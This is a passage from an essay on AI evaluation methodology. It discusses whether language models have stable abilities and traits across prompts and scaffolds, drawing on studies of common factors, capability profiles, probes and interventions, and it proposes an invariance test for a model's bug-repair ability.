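If a model has a general ability, it should do well on many different tests. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study, which Jo and Wilson cite, points to a single common factor in language models, meaning one number per model that accounts for much of the agreement between its scores on different tests. Hardy and colleagues' results also suggest that something carries over from one benchmark to another. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

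A common factor is weaker evidence than it may seem. Differences in model size could produce one, just as they may explain why scores on benchmarks for different abilities are correlated. More importantly, a factor describes differences *between* models. A study that tests each model in only one configuration could find a strong factor even if every model's score would fall sharply under another prompt.

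Profiles of separate abilities can be more informative because they help predict performance on particular tasks. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare having a profile to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres. This is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85 per cent of past attempts, because anyone who knows the height of the next bar can then predict the result.

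One study rates how much each benchmark question demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think, on a scale from 0 to 5. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rules. The study then uses a system's right and wrong answers to estimate, for each capability, the level of demand at which the system begins to fail. Across the six AI systems profiled, these levels varied more between capabilities than between model families.

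Successfully predicting performance on new tasks would be strong evidence for a lasting ability. So far, Prunty and colleagues have checked their method on synthetic agents, where it could recover the abilities the researchers had put in. This shows that the arithmetic works if such abilities exist, but not that real models have them. They recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

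A profile might hold only for the configuration in which the tester measured it, even if it perfectly predicted the model's results on new tasks there. An athlete who clears two metres in running shoes may not do so in boots. To show that an ability is stable, the tester would have to build the profile in one scaffold and check whether it predicts which tasks the model solves in another.

### Evidence from inside the model

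Researchers who study grammar have tried reading a model's probabilities directly instead of relying on its answers. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, they can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Or they can ask the model in a prompt which word should come next.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. They tested six models, the largest of which were early versions of GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as prompting. The less a prompt's task resembled simply continuing a sentence, the less its results agreed with the probabilities.

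They suggest, partly in answer to Katzir, that a model's competence might lie in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its responses to prompts. The models they tested are now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows how a model can have information that it doesn't use when prompted for it.

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using the internal states of small open models. On syntax, the probe scored 97 per cent, while prompting the same models yielded only 56.1 per cent. Training the models to follow instructions hardly changed the probe's results but significantly improved the prompted answers about grammar.

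He and colleagues go too far in treating the probe's results as a reliable measure of competence. The probe was trained on labelled examples, whereas the prompted model was given only the question, so the comparison favours the probe. The network also may not use the information that a classifier can find in it.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the model's internal states. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes research in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states made the model worse at choosing the right verb, which shows that it had been using that information. To support a claim that an ability is stable, researchers would have to find the same mechanism at work under several prompts and show that a failure under one of them comes from something other than that mechanism.

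A model may sometimes perform a task without relying on a single mechanism. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a study in which language models did arithmetic with many small rules, each covering a narrow range of numbers. In another study they discuss, models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but failed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map implied by the models' predictions was full of impossible streets. A model like this does well in familiar conditions without having a single ability that would carry over to other conditions.

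In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) warn against relying on internal evidence alone. For example, a probe trained on affirmative sentences seemed to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, but it stopped working on sentences that contained a negation. They conclude that researchers also need to observe behaviour in many different contexts. Someone who wants to know whether a model has the same ability in two scaffolds therefore needs to test it in both.

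### Abilities compared with personality-like traits

People also describe models as cautious, agreeable or stubborn. These are propensities, and varying behaviour counts against a stable propensity in a way it doesn't count against a stable ability. If a model is cautious under one system prompt and reckless under another, we can say at most that it tends to be cautious under the first, not that it is really cautious and merely failed to show it under the second.

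The distinction between level and order also applies to traits. Most people are quieter in a library than at a party, but the most talkative person at the party may still be the most talkative in the library. If a friendly system prompt makes every model more agreeable but leaves their order unchanged, the differences between them are stable even though no model has a fixed level of agreeableness. If the prompt reverses the order, it makes little sense to ask which model is more agreeable.

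A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. Friedman and Duede use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, but acceptance can depend on the stakes.

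Suppose a model calls an investment safe when the user is playing a stock-market game but risky when the user wants to invest a pension. A questionnaire with one fixed prompt can't show whether the model has a stable view of the investment. The tester has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately.

### A test of invariance

Invariance means that a test measures the same thing in the same way under different conditions. Suppose a developer claims that model A is good at repairing bugs whatever the scaffold. The following procedure would test the claim:

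1. State the ability, the range of scaffolds, and whether the claim is about A's level or about its order among other models.
2. Run several models in every scaffold on the same bugs, with several attempts at each. Hardy and colleagues rarely had repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so they couldn't fully separate special effects of a combination from chance.
3. Leave out one scaffold, use the results from the rest to predict A's score in it, and fix the acceptable error in advance. Then do the same for each of the others.
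4. Compare which bugs A repairs as well as how many. A new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its total.
5. If a prediction fails, remove the suspected obstacle and nothing else, then test again.

For the third step, suppose A repairs 60, 65 and 70 per cent of the bugs in three scaffolds, an average of 65. Five other models average 50 per cent in the same three scaffolds and 58 in a fourth. If the fourth scaffold helps every model equally, A should score 8 points above its average there, or 73. The tester has decided to accept an error of 5 points, so a result of 71 would fit the prediction but 52 would not. If a score is close to zero or 100, the tester should make the prediction in log-odds.

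What the tester can claim depends on the result.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The predictions are accurate, for scores and for individual bugs | A has a stable ability across this range of scaffolds |
| The scores are wrong, but the models keep their order | A is better or worse than the other models across this range, but it has no single level |
| The order changes, and removing one irrelevant obstacle restores it | The obstacle was hiding an ability |
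| The order changes, and nothing the tester tries restores it | Each system has its own result, and none of them belongs to the model alone |

A developer who claims only that A *can* repair these bugs doesn't need to pass this test. Reliable success in one scaffold is enough, as long as the scaffold doesn't supply the repairs. The test is for people who want to extend a result to an untested configuration.

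Even then, success applies only to scaffolds similar to those tested. A scaffold with a new kind of tool may not be similar enough. For example, no number of tests without Python could have shown how much Claude Sonnet 4.6 would gain from it in *MathConstraint*.
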